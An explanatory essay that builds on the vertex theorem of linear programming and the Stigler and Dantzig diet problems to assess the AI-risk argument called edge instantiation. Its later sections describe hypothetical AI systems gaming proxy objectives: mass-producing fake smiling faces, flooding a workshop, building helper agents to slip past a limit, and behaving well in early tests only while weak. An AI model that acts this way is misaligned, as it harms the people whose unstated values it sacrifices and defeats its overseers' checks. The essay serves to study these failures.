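# Corner solutions in linear programming and the edge instantiation problem

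## What linear programming proves about corners

Linear programming is a branch of mathematics for finding the best plan when every effect is proportional, so that twice as much flour costs twice as much and supplies twice the calories. Planners in industry, agriculture and services have used it since the late 1940s. Its best-known theorem is that, under mild conditions, some best plan lies at a corner of the set of allowed plans. Writers on AI risk have borrowed this result to suggest that a powerful optimizer will satisfy its stated goal in an extreme way that its designers did not intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of these writers, named this outcome edge instantiation. The theorem is exact and easy to prove, but it covers less than readers might assume from the word "corner".

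A linear program has an objective, which is the quantity to make as large (or as small) as possible, and a list of constraints. Objective and constraints alike only add up fixed multiples of the variables, with no powers or products. The points that satisfy every constraint form the feasible region. A small example:

maximize 3x + 2y
subject to x + y ≤ 4, 0 ≤ x ≤ 3, 0 ≤ y ≤ 3.

The variables x and y can represent the hours a workshop spends on two products. An hour on the first product earns 3 and an hour on the second earns 2. The workshop is open for four hours, and each product's machine can run for at most three. The feasible region is a square with one corner cut off, so it has five sides.

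A vertex, or corner, is a feasible point that is not the midpoint of any two other feasible points. The point (2, 2) on the sloping side is not a vertex because it is halfway between (3, 1) and (1, 3). A constraint "binds" at a point where it holds with equality. In two dimensions, a vertex is a point where two sides meet and both of their constraints bind.

| Vertex | Binding constraints | 3x + 2y |
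|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | x ≤ 3, y ≥ 0 | 9 |
| (3, 1) | x ≤ 3, x + y ≤ 4 | 11 |
| (1, 3) | x + y ≤ 4, y ≤ 3 | 9 |
| (0, 3) | x ≥ 0, y ≤ 3 | 6 |

The best vertex is (3, 1), where 3x + 2y equals 11. No other feasible point does better, because 3x + 2y equals x + 2(x + y), which is at most 3 + 2 × 4 = 11.

### The theorem and its proof

If a linear program has an optimum and its feasible region contains no straight line that extends forever in both directions, then at least one vertex is optimal.

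To prove it, take an optimum p that is not a vertex. By definition p is the midpoint of two other feasible points, so there is a direction d for which p + d and p − d are both feasible. Because the objective is linear, moving from p to these two points changes the score by equal and opposite amounts. Neither move can raise the score, since p is optimal, so neither changes it. The score is therefore constant along the whole line through p in direction d.

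Every constraint that binds at p still binds as we move along the line, because if a step in one direction loosened it, the opposite step would violate it. The region contains no whole line, so in at least one direction we must reach a constraint that did not bind at p. The point where we first reach one scores as high as p and has at least one more binding constraint. If that point is not a vertex, we can repeat the argument from there. The program has finitely many constraints, so this process must eventually reach a vertex.

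With the objective x + y, for instance, the point (2, 2) is optimal with a score of 4. Moving from there towards (3, 1) keeps the score at 4 until x reaches its limit of 3 at (3, 1), which is a vertex.

Every optimum of a linear program, vertex or not, lies on the boundary of the feasible region, unless the objective is constant. At a point where no constraint binds, a small step in any direction is feasible, and some direction raises the objective, so the point cannot be optimal. At (2, 1) in the example, increasing x slightly raises the objective.

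Each condition in the theorem excludes a real case. If the workshop had to deliver five hours of x, no point would satisfy all the constraints and there would be nothing to optimize. If there were no limit on x or on total hours, the score could grow without end and no plan would be best. The region must also contain no line. Suppose we maximize x subject to x ≤ 1 and let y take any value. Every point with x = 1 is optimal, but the region has no vertex because every point in it is the midpoint of the points just above and below it. The *Week 2 Lecture Notes* of an MIT optimization course show that a non-empty region contains no line exactly when, for every linear objective, either the score can improve without limit or some vertex is optimal. Practical problems rarely involve a region that contains a line, because amounts of food or hours of work cannot go below zero, and that alone rules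 out a line.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that at least one vertex is optimal, but other points may be just as good. Under the objective x + y, every point on the side from (3, 1) to (1, 3) scores 4, so an optimizer could correctly return the even split at (2, 2), which is not a corner. According to *Solutions of Linear Programs*, a set of lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London, the optimal set contains either one point or infinitely many.

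Ties also mark the weights at which the best point jumps from one corner to another. Swapping the weights in the example, so that the objective is 2x + 3y, moves the best point from (3, 1) to (1, 3), again with a score of 11. A much smaller change can cause the same jump. With weights of 2.01 on x and 2 on y, the best plan gives three hours to x; with 2 on x and 2.01 on y, it gives one. No point between the two corners is ever the unique best. The jump hardly affects the objective, since the two corners then differ by 0.02, but it can greatly affect anything the objective leaves out, and a designer who had the weights wrong by half a percent would get no warning. However, the best point stays the same over wide ranges of weights. For example, (3, 1) is best whenever both weights are positive and x has the larger one.

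A vertex does not have to look extreme either. At (3, 1) the workshop runs one machine to its limit, but y = 1 is well inside its range of 0 to 3. A corner is a point where constraints cross, and whether that point is strange depends on who set the constraints and how tightly.

Wallingford and Masters (2025), in *Least-cost diets to teach optimization and consumer behavior*, looked for the cheapest way to feed a 30-year-old woman on corn flour, black beans and butternut squash while keeping her iron and vitamin A within safe bounds and her energy at 2,330 kilocalories a day. The optimum is 4.82 servings of corn flour, 1.14 of beans and 0.94 of squash, for $2.48. This is a vertex, where the iron minimum, the vitamin A minimum and the energy requirement all bind. It is also recognizably the "three sisters" diet on which Indigenous peoples of the Americas have long lived.

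By contrast, an earlier step in the same exercise has only beans and squash on the menu and no energy requirement. The cheapest corner is 6.30 servings of beans and 0.94 of squash. These quantities look ordinary, but they supply only 878 kilocalories, and anyone who kept to them would starve. An ordinary-looking corner can therefore be safe or dangerous, and the theorem doesn't establish which.

### Stigler's diet and the short shopping list

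Most of the entries in a corner solution tend to be zero. In a problem with n variables, a corner needs n independent binding constraints, because with fewer, one could move both ways along some direction and remain feasible. If the program has only a few constraints besides those that forbid negative amounts, the rest of the n must be nonnegativity constraints, each of which sets a variable to zero when it binds.

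The classic example is a diet problem that the economist George Stigler published in 1945. He used retail prices for 77 foods and official minimums for calories and eight nutrients to look for the cheapest adequate diet for a year. A vertex in this problem needs 77 binding constraints. At most nine can be nutritional minimums, so at least 68 must set the quantity of a food to zero. The diet at any vertex therefore contains at most nine of the 77 foods, whatever their prices or nutritional content.

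The actual optimum has five foods. Google's *The Stigler Diet Problem*, a tutorial for its optimization software, solves the problem with Stigler's data and lists them with their annual costs: dried navy beans ($22.28), wheat flour ($10.77), cabbage ($4.09), spinach ($1.83) and beef liver ($0.69). Calories, calcium, vitamin A, riboflavin and vitamin C are exactly at their minimums, while protein is twice its minimum and iron five times. The five binding minimums and the 72 foods at zero make 77 binding constraints. At the 1939 prices in the table, the diet includes about 378 pounds of beans a year, or a little over a pound a day.

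Stigler had no method for solving such a problem exactly. He pruned the list by hand, dropping a food whenever some mixture of others was better on every count, and arrived at a diet costing $39.93 a year. *Stigler's diet problem* (Gass and Harris, 2001) gives the true minimum as $39.69. Google's total is three cents lower only because it uses a year of 365 days instead of 365.25. Stigler's diet and the optimal one share four of their five foods, but the optimal diet has liver instead of evaporated milk.

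That exact figure came from the first large test of the simplex method, which George Dantzig had devised in 1947. By the vertex theorem, some corner is optimal, so the method can search the corners and ignore the infinitely many points between them. Stigler's problem still allows some 460 billion ways of choosing which constraints bind, though most of them correspond to no feasible diet. The simplex method moves through the corners in an organized way and normally visits very few. Google's software solved Stigler's problem in 14 steps and a millisecond. In 1947 the calculation took nine clerks with desk calculators about 120 man-days, and the diet they found was 24 cents cheaper than Stigler's.

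Stigler wrote of his result that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone", as quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist. Low-cost diets designed by professional dieticians of the time were two or three times as expensive. Stigler attributed this to the dieticians' concern for taste, variety and the prestige of certain foods, whereas his objective included only money. He also observed that a slightly larger budget would buy a much more varied diet, so there were far more normal diets near the odd cheapest point that cost hardly any more.

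### Dantzig's diet

In the early 1950s Dantzig moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. His doctor told him to lose weight, so he decided to use a linear program to choose his meals. He told the story in *The Diet Problem* (1990), an essay that Conversable Economist quotes at length.

This time Dantzig ignored cost. He wanted to feel as full as possible on fewer than 1,500 calories a day. He had no direct measure of fullness, so he used the weight of each food minus the weight of the water in it. He had data on more than 500 foods punched onto cards and fed into RAND's IBM 701 computer. The optimal diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he read it to his wife, Anne, over the telephone that evening, she found the other items a bit weird but conceivable.

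The cause was an error in the data. Dantzig's source listed vinegar as a weak acid with zero water content, so every gallon counted in full towards the feeling of fullness. (If vinegar had also used up none of the calorie allowance or any other limited quantity, the program would have had no finite optimum.) Dantzig decided that vinegar was not a food, removed it and ran the program again.

The next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. Dantzig tried four of them in a cup of hot water at breakfast and had to spit out the brine. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor replied that none was needed because most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day, and by his account this was how upper bounds on variables entered linear programming. The next solution included two pounds of bran a day. Anne doubted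 that he would make it to the hospital, so they capped the bran too. The solution after that was almost the same, but with two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead of bran. Anne then picked out the good ideas from the menus and put him on her own diet, and he lost 22 pounds.

Of the four menus, only the vinegar one came from bad data. An accurate table would have shown that vinegar is nearly all water and removed its advantage. Accurate data would not have removed the bouillon cubes, which are dry and weigh a lot for their calories. The model had no limit on salt because the people who wrote the requirements had never met anyone who needed to be told not to eat that much. The bran and molasses menus also came from missing limits. The objective contributed too, since it counted the second pound of bran as being as filling as the first. Objectives with diminishing returns behave differently.

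The sequence also shows why one patch led to the next. A new cap cuts off part of the feasible region, which creates new corners. In the workshop example, limiting x to 2 moves the optimum from (3, 1) to (2, 2), which used to be in the middle of a side and is now a corner. The program is still linear, so the solution is again at a corner. If the cap was on bran, the new solution includes whatever food is most like bran but isn't covered by the cap. Dantzig found each missing limit only when he read a solution that violated it.

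The story has probably been embellished. Dantzig wrote it down almost forty years later. Jiří Matoušek and Bernd Gärtner retell it in *Optimized Diet*, a section of their textbook, with several liters of vinegar instead of his 500 gallons, and say only that its truth is "not entirely out of the question". Their own example shows the same mechanism. The problem is to find the cheapest side dish of carrot, cabbage and pickled cucumber that meets three nutritional minimums, and the optimum is 9.5 grams of carrot, 38 of cabbage and 290 of pickled cucumber. They suggest the same remedy as Dantzig, an upper limit, in this case on the cucumber.

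Adding enough such limits fixes the problem. Wallingford and Masters note that early diet models often had only minimums for a few nutrients, so their solutions contained extreme quantities of a few foods. Their full classroom model has 21 minimums, 16 maximums and a fixed energy total. Its solution is still a corner, but it consists of familiar foods that students can imagine eating. Setting those limits took nutrition scientists decades of research.

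## The argument that powerful optimizers choose extreme solutions

Diet modellers could keep adding limits until the menus looked normal, because they knew what a normal meal was and could read each menu before anyone ate it. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this approach would fail with a sufficiently powerful AI system. In *Edge instantiation*, a page on the website Arbital last edited in March 2016, he imagines designers who want some outcome X and give an agent an objective that seems to score X highly. The agent then looks for the solution that scores highest. He suggests that for most objectives people might write down or teach, this solution will be at an edge of the solution space that people would regard as a "weird extreme". It may be a very unnatural instance of X, or not an X at all.

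Yudkowsky hypothesizes that the problem will matter in practice for advanced AI and that most simple fixes will fail, but he doesn't claim that it is unsolvable. He supports the hypothesis with thought experiments and gives no proof or experimental results.

The argument has two premises. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, so a clever system will not necessarily pursue what its designers meant. The second, the complexity of value, is that no short formula captures everything people care about. If one did, designers could use it as the objective, and even the most extreme high-scoring plan would be what they wanted. Extreme solutions are therefore a problem only where the objective is incomplete.

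### From corners to goals in general

Yudkowsky's page does not mention linear programming. The comparison comes from Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) states the vertex theorem and then extends it. Soares writes that "for intuitively similar reasons" the best solution to a goal tends to be on a vertex, edge or hyperface of the space of possibilities. (A hyperface is a flat side of a region with many dimensions.) He gives an example of this step but does not prove it. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), the paper was the last of six that set out the institute's research agenda, and a workshop accepted a revised version in 2016.

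Soares arrived at this wording after a reader complained. His first version hedged the theorem and the analogy in the same way: in linear programming the maximum "tends to" occur on a vertex, and "similarly" the best solution to a goal "tends to" occur on an edge or hyperface. In a LessWrong forum thread, also titled *The Value Learning Problem*, the reader objected that the first statement is a theorem. The second used "tends" in a much weaker sense and reached a much weaker conclusion, since a point can be on a hyperface without being anywhere near a vertex. More broadly, the reader complained that the paper used the same tone for uncontroversial theorems, common beliefs among AI safety researchers and claims that were probably false. Soares then identified the first statement as a theorem and replaced "similarly" with "for intuitively similar reasons", which distinguishes the theorem from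 the analogy but gives no new reason to believe the analogy.

Another commenter in the thread pointed out that the choice of algorithm matters even in linear programming. When several solutions tie, the simplex method returns a vertex, while interior-point algorithms, which approach the answer from inside the feasible region, return the center of the optimal face.

### Smiling faces

Soares's example starts from Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a simple system to recognize happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and then build a more intelligent system that would act to produce as much happiness as possible. Yudkowsky replied that such a system would fill all the space it could ever reach with tiny molecular smiley faces. In Soares's version, the system makes vast numbers of cheap animatronic figures that trigger the recognizer. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

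Soares describes the possible outcomes along three axes: the number of human-shaped objects that appear happy, their average size, and their average moral worth. Almost all human experience has been in one small region of this space, where the objects are about two meters tall and have moral worth. Hibbard's objective includes only the number of objects. The highest numbers require small objects, and the smallest objects that can imitate happiness have little or no moral worth.

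The matter in eight billion people weighing 70 kilograms each would make about 560 trillion one-gram faces. Halving the mass of each face would double the count, so the plan that produces the most faces uses the smallest face that the recognizer still accepts.

The vertex theorem does not cover this example, because the limit on material applies to count multiplied by size, and a linear program allows no products of variables. Size goes to its minimum for a simpler reason, which is that larger faces use more material without increasing the objective. A feature that affects neither material use nor the objective is not pushed toward any particular value. For example, if yellow and blue faces take the same material and the recognizer accepts both, either color does equally well.

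Soares supports his argument with a remark by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook. In *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on the website Edge.org, Russell (2014) considers a system that optimizes a function of n variables when the objective depends on only k of them. He writes that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. He compares this to the old stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which people get exactly what they ask for.

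The word "often" matters here, as the two-product workshop shows. Suppose the owner cares about both products but tells the optimizer to maximize only x, the hours spent on the first. If the workshop opens for four hours, the optimizer sets x to its limit of 3, and y can be anything from 0 to 1 without changing the score. If it opens for only three hours, x uses all three and y must be 0. The omitted variable is forced to its minimum only when it competes with the objective for a scarce resource. Russell did not say how common such competition is, though later authors have proved results about omitted variables under stated conditions.

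Yudkowsky paraphrases Russell's point in a stronger form, saying that maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to set all the unconstrained ones to extremes. He infers that a universe with the greatest possible number of paperclips contains no humans, and that maximizing human safety would drive human freedom to zero. The first conclusion involves a clear tradeoff, since humans are made of matter that could become paperclips. The second needs the further assumption that any remaining freedom, however small, reduces safety.

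Soares also uses "edge" in a looser sense. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed that a system would become curious and creative if its goal was to keep finding new ways to compress its observations. Soares answers that such a system could instead build devices that show it a long series of encrypted data and then reveal the key. The data would look random until the key made them highly compressible, so the score would rise without any discovery. Soares calls this a "weird" edge-case. The solution is unusual, but it doesn't push any obvious quantity to the end of its range, as happened with the size of the faces. The theorem is about the boundary of a region, and an unusual solution doesn't have to be on that boundary.

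The only real case in this part of Soares's report also involves a solution that was surprising more than extreme. Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to develop an oscillating circuit. The algorithm turned the printed tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines. A model of the board that included only the features people thought relevant would have excluded this solution. Even a simple search can therefore find solutions its designers never considered.

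### The cauldron and its patches

Yudkowsky uses the story of the sorcerer's apprentice to argue that patches fail. A designer tells an agent to fill a cauldron and expects it to add about four buckets of water and stop. If the objective rises with the amount of water, 4,000 buckets score higher than four, and the agent floods the workplace.

If the designer foresees this and forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material, the agent can stay within that limit while building other agents, which then build more agents that flood the workplace. Yudkowsky calls this pattern the nearest unblocked neighbor. When a designer rules out one extreme solution, the best remaining one is often a similar solution that the rule does not cover. Soares describes a similar sequence for smiles. Designers who require real humans get drugged humans, and if they ban drugs, the system, which is still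 maximizing the number of smiles, stimulates the pleasure centers of the brain directly.

Dantzig's diet is a real parallel, because molasses replaced bran in the solution once he capped bran. But he could in principle have capped every food, since he was choosing from a fixed list, whereas nobody has a complete list of the actions open to a capable agent.

A more promising patch is to remove the reward for extra water by assigning a score of 1 if the cauldron has at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Yudkowsky answers that an agent in an uncertain world would maximize the probability of scoring 1. If four buckets give a 99.9% chance of success, the agent could raise that to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron in case one of them breaks or someone removes water. The gain is only 0.0009, but nothing else in the objective counts against building the helpers.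 A penalty for flooding greater than 0.0009 would reverse the choice, but the designer would have to think of including it.

The last patch changes the agent instead of the objective. A satisficer accepts any option above a set threshold and does not seek the best one. If the threshold is an expected score of 0.999, four buckets and the flood are both good enough, so the outcome depends on which acceptable plan the agent considers first. Yudkowsky suggests that some part of the agent might rank plans by another measure, such as how little disk space they use, and that the flood might rank first. The satisficer might also build a second agent that maximizes, since this would meet the threshold.

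This result is weaker than the others. The flood is the best plan for a maximizer with the wrong objective, but only an acceptable one for a satisficer. A satisficer that tries ordinary plans first would fill the cauldron and stop. The thought experiment cannot show how likely the flood is, because that depends on how the agent generates its plans.

Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect more trouble as systems improve. Advanced agents would search more plans than people can imagine, so designers could not check beforehand that the best one is safe. A system could also behave well only because it cannot yet carry out plans that better satisfy its objective. For example, a weak system meant to produce smiles can do so only by making people happy, and its designers conclude that the objective works. Later it gains the ability to make molecular smiling faces instead. Yudkowsky warns that early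 testing could therefore give false reassurance. This also makes his hypothesis hard to test, because today's systems could behave well whether or not he is right.

### Three ways out

Yudkowsky lists three possible remedies and says there may be others. Designers could build an objective that covers everything people value, so that no important variable is left out and pushed to an extreme. They could limit how hard the system optimizes at every stage of its reasoning, so that it finds only solutions people consider normal. Or they could make the system prefer plans with little impact on the world.

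He considered all of them unsolved. Nobody had a formula for low impact that matched the intuitive idea, and some strange solutions have little impact anyway. For example, holding a photograph of a smile up to a camera would satisfy a crude smile detector and change almost nothing else. MIRI's research agenda of the same year, by Taylor et al. (2016), includes impact measures and "mild optimization" as research areas. Developers now train language models with penalties that crudely limit optimization.

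An objective that covers everything people value once seemed the least practical option, because someone would have to specify it. Language models have made it less obvious that this option is impractical.

### Whether language models supply the missing objective

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that researchers at MIRI should become more optimistic because GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released that year, could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person and generally did what users intended instead of what they literally said. He expected that people would soon be able to use a model's ratings of outcomes as an adequate "human value function". He listed edge instantiation among the difficulties that earlier writers had foreseen in specifying such a function. He did not expect near-future AIs to fail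 dramatically at filling a cauldron.

Barnett argued that people had thought it hard to write down a usable function that matched human judgment, and that this part of the problem now looked easier. Some of his critics missed the limits of this claim. He did not say that MIRI had expected AI to be unable to understand human values, or that GPT-4 cared about maximizing them.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments under Barnett's post that he had always expected a superintelligence to predict human judgments easily. He said the hard part was getting the right content into a system's preferences, not just into its predictive model. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might include such bearings if anyone could build it, but they are not the obstacle. In 2024 he made the same point in a note added to *The Hidden Complexity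 of Wishes*, an older essay of his that Barnett had quoted. He wrote that the essay's point concerns what an AI would have to want, not what it could understand.

Another critic said that asking GPT-4 what is good is like dialing a random phone number and asking whoever answers. A defender of Barnett's view responded that a language model built into the system would be a much better adviser than a stranger, because it would have the same information as the system and could keep up with its reasoning.

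In another comment under Barnett's post, Yudkowsky accepted that language models might be a small reason for hope, because human-readable sentences could be at the center of an AI's thinking, but he saw the opacity of deep learning as a much larger reason for pessimism. He also argued that the values most worth giving an AI, such as "low impact" or "soft optimization", are missing from its training data because humans do not have them. A commenter replied that the data do include these ideas because people write about them. Both can be right, since a model can learn what low impact means from a text without seeing many examples of people practicing it.

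Much of the dispute is about whether a system would pursue a good objective. Edge instantiation raises the separate question of whether maximizing that objective would still produce good outcomes. Barnett's evidence comes from ordinary requests and moral questions. A model could agree with people about nearly all of these and still overrate a few bizarre outcomes, and a powerful search for the highest score would tend to find those outcomes. The commenter Vojta Kovarik granted that current language models care about people's preferences, but similarly asked whether this would survive a large increase in optimization pressure. Barnett answered demands of this kind by saying that "about as good as humans" is a reasonable standard, and that a higher one is inconsistent with MIRI's earlier essays.

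Barnett seems right about the usual version of the cauldron story. Designers no longer have to express "fill the cauldron" as a formula about water, and a model that interprets the request as people intend it is unlikely to flood the room. His argument is weaker against the hypothesis about powerful search, because searching for the plan a model rates highest may give bad results even if the model judges everyday plans well.

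### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on roughly these six steps, though they do not present it as a numbered proof. The vertex theorem supports only step 3.

1. Designers give a system an objective that omits some of what they care about. This follows from the complexity of value if people must write the objective by hand. Language models make it less certain for everyday tasks.
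2. The system searches a wide range of plans and carries out the one with the highest score. By the orthogonality thesis, intelligence alone would not lead it to protect what the objective omits. Whether a real system searches this way, or finds the best plan if it does, depends on its design and training.
3. The highest-scoring plan is on the boundary of the set of possible plans. **The theorem supports this step when the objective and all the constraints are linear.** For other goals, Soares offers an analogy.
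4. People would find that plan strange, because it pushes omitted variables to extremes. Russell says that this happens often. It depends on what the omitted variables compete with, and the optimal corner of a well-constrained diet model is an ordinary meal.
5. The strange plan is harmful. This requires that at least one of the variables at an extreme matters to people, and that the extreme is a bad one.
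6. Simple patches lead to another harmful extreme. The theorem gives no reason to think that the new best corner of a patched linear program is as bad as the old one. The case for this step is the cauldron, the smiling faces and the difficulty of listing everything a capable agent might do.

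## Theorems for objectives that are not linear

Soares offered only an analogy for objectives that are not linear. Mathematicians have theorems that locate the optimum for many of these objectives, and its location depends on how the objective curves.

### The workshop with curved objectives

Suppose the workshop keeps its limits (x + y ≤ 4, with x and y each between 0 and 3) and changes only its objective.

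| Objective | Shape | Best point | Score | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x − 1)² + (y − 1)² | convex | (3, 0) and (0, 3) | 5 | two corners |
| √x + √y | concave | (2, 2) | 2.83 | middle of the sloping side |
| −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² | concave | (1, 1) | 0 | interior |

A function is convex if the line segment joining any two points of its graph never passes below the graph, and concave if the segment never passes above it. A linear function is both.

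The first objective is the squared distance from (1, 1), so its maximum is at the feasible point farthest from (1, 1), which is a corner. The third objective is the negative of the first, so its maximum is at (1, 1). The workshop uses two of its four hours at that point and no constraint binds, so even the weaker claim that the optimum lies on the boundary is false for this objective.

The second objective has diminishing returns, meaning each further hour on a product adds less than the hour before. At (3, 1), the best point for 3x + 2y, an extra minute on the first product adds about 58% as much as an extra minute on the second. Shifting time to the second product therefore raises the score until an extra minute adds the same amount on either product, at (2, 2). This solution is on the boundary because the four-hour limit still binds, but it is not at a corner.

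Diminishing returns also remove the sudden jumps. In the linear version, changing the weights from 2.01 and 2 to 2 and 2.01 moved two hours of work from one product to the other. With the same weights on √x and √y, the change moves 72 seconds of work. But sufficiently uneven weights still produce a corner. The best point for 3√x + √y is (3, 1), because x would be 3.6 if the machine could run that long.

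### Bauer's maximum principle

Heinz Bauer published the general rule for convex objectives in 1958. A region is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. On a closed and bounded convex region, a continuous convex objective has a maximum at an extreme point, which is another name for a vertex.

The proof for a flat-sided region like the workshop's uses the fact that every point in the region is a weighted average of the corners. A convex function's value at that point is no higher than the same weighted average of its values at the corners. That average cannot exceed the largest corner value, so some corner is at least as good as every other point.

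Ball (2023) proves in *Bauer's Maximum Principle for Quasiconvex Functions* that the objective need only be quasiconvex, a weaker condition which means that its value at any point between two others never exceeds the larger of its values at those two points. For example, √(3x + 2y) is quasiconvex. It is also concave, yet its best point is the corner (3, 1), because taking a square root does not change which plan scores higher. Diminishing returns on the total score therefore do not move the optimum. A mixture becomes attractive when each product has its own diminishing returns.

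The principle gives less information on a round region such as a disk. No point on the rim is halfway between two other points of the disk, so every rim point is extreme, and the principle shows only that some best point is on the rim.

### The engineers' maxim

Engineers tend to expect optima in the middle. The eighth law in the Space Systems Laboratory's *Akin's Laws of Spacecraft Design*, which Akin first wrote for his students, is "In nature, the optimum is almost always in the middle somewhere." Akin advises distrusting anyone who asserts otherwise.

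John D. Cook's blog post *Natural optima occur in the middle* notes that linear programming instead implies that optima occur at the extremes, and offers two ways to reconcile these views. Nature may be roughly linear over a useful range but curve enough near the extremes to move the optimum back toward the middle. Or an optimum at an extreme may be a sign that the model is unrealistic. Dantzig's 200 bouillon cubes fit the second explanation well.

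The maxim is a rule of thumb, and readers of Cook's post found exceptions. One pointed out that people rarely call something an optimization problem when the answer is obviously an extreme, so the cases they remember tend to have answers in the middle. Another described chemical reactions that work best under the harshest conditions available.

Even where the maxim is true of nature, an optimizer maximizes the objective it is given. Suppose people value √x + √y but the workshop's optimizer is given only √x. The diminishing returns on y are real, but they don't affect the optimizer's choice because the proxy objective omits y.

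### Omitted variables without corners

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes this kind of omission in a model that does not assume linearity. A state of the world consists of L attributes. True utility U and a cost C both rise with every attribute, and a state is feasible only if C is at most zero. Each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy objective rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest.

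Their Theorem 1 shows that if the optimizer settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its floor there. Suppose one omitted attribute were above its floor. The optimizer could lower it slightly without changing the proxy score. This would reduce the cost, leaving room to raise some attribute that the proxy includes. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy score, so the original state was not the best one. The argument does not require the feasible set to have corners or flat sides.

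Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a content recommendation system. Its designers care about four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The paper gives no floors for the attributes, but zero is the natural floor because a square rises with its attribute only from zero upward.

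The best state is (5, 5, 5, 5), worth 20. A proxy that counts only the first two attributes, revenue and engagement, leads to about (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), worth 14.1. A proxy that sums the square roots of those two attributes leads to the same point. Its diminishing returns keep revenue and engagement in balance, but diversity and well-being still go to zero. Both the best state and the state reached under the proxies are extreme points of this rounded region, just as every point on the rim of a disk is an extreme point of the disk, so being extreme does not distinguish the good outcome from the bad one.

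The damage may also come late. Starting from (4, 4, 4, 4), where true utility is 16, the optimizer could first use the spare capacity to raise revenue and engagement to 5.83 each, which raises true utility to 19.7. After that, it can increase revenue and engagement only by reducing diversity and well-being, and true utility falls to 14.1. Someone who checked only the early results would conclude that the proxy worked.

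One remedy in the paper is to forbid any change in the omitted attributes. With the same numbers, the optimizer would then stop at 19.7. To enforce the rule, though, designers would need to know which attributes they had omitted and be able to measure them.

### Competition for a shared resource

Theorem 1 depends heavily on the assumption that C rises with every attribute, which means that all the attributes draw on a shared resource and giving up some of one always allows more of another. The assumption fails in the original workshop because, once the first machine is at its three-hour limit, cutting y frees time that the machine cannot use.

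An omitted attribute may also help the proxy. Suppose each hour on the first product requires half an hour on the second, perhaps because the second product is a component of the first. Maximizing x alone then gives x = 2.67 and y = 1.33. Likewise, if a recommender earns nothing once its users leave, maximizing its revenue favors maintaining some community well-being, but no more than revenue requires.

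Real cases fall between these extremes, and the theorem cannot show how many are close to the competitive one. Russell wrote that omitted variables "often" go to their limits. The theorem shows that they do when the optimizer can always convert them into something the objective counts.

### How bad the result can be

An attribute can be at its floor without disaster if the floor is high enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 gives a condition under which there is no limit to the harm. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the cost limit and are worth at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that either violates the cost limit or is worth less than u. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any u, a low enough floor on an omitted attribute guarantees that true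 utility ends no higher than u. If it doesn't hold, the guarantee fails for some proxy.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives a two-attribute example of how much the result of optimizing a proxy depends on the floor. The attributes are happiness x and beauty y, true utility is x + y, and the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. With both floors at zero, the best state is about (3.32, 3.32), with a utility of 6.64. A proxy that counts only happiness leads to about (4.25, 0), with a utility of 4.25. This is a loss if the world starts at (3, 3), where utility is 6, but a small improvement if it starts at (2, 2), where utility is 4.

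Lowering the floor on beauty to −10 moves the proxy's optimum to about (4.32, −10), which has a true value of −5.68. The optimizer gives up ten units of beauty for 0.07 units of happiness because it accepts any loss outside the proxy in exchange for any gain in the proxy, however small.

Diminishing returns make this worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that their condition holds if the utility from each additional unit of resource spent on an attribute shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows, along with some technical requirements. Diminishing returns favor a mixture when the objective counts everything, but if it leaves something out, they ensure that the optimizer keeps sacrificing something scarce and valuable for more of what is already plentiful.

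Neth objects that the compactness condition is too weak, because it can hold even when the floors prevent any harm, as in the start from (2, 2). It is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. If utility has a minimum, every state that satisfies the resource constraint has at least that utility. The set of all these states ignores the floors, so it extends downward without limit and is not compact. Yet x + y can be rescaled to stay between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of states, and the proxy still leads to the wrong state.

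Neth proposes two simpler conditions. Under Minimal Balance, every best feasible state has at least one omitted attribute above its floor, so maximizing the proxy cannot produce a best state. Under Actual Balance, some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's, so maximizing the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing. Starting from (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance because no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but starting from (2, 2) does not.

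Actual Balance seems the most useful of these conditions because people can argue about whether it holds in a particular case. Suppose, for example, that no amount of safety would make people accept a world with no freedom. If freedom also competes with safety in the way the model assumes, a system that fully maximizes safety makes things worse. Neth notes, however, that the result concerns the long run and does not establish how soon the decline begins.

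### Proxies that leave nothing out

Neth also points out that the model covers only "subset proxies", which ignore some attributes. Other proxies could include everything people care about but give it the wrong weights, or could measure something else that usually accompanies what people want.

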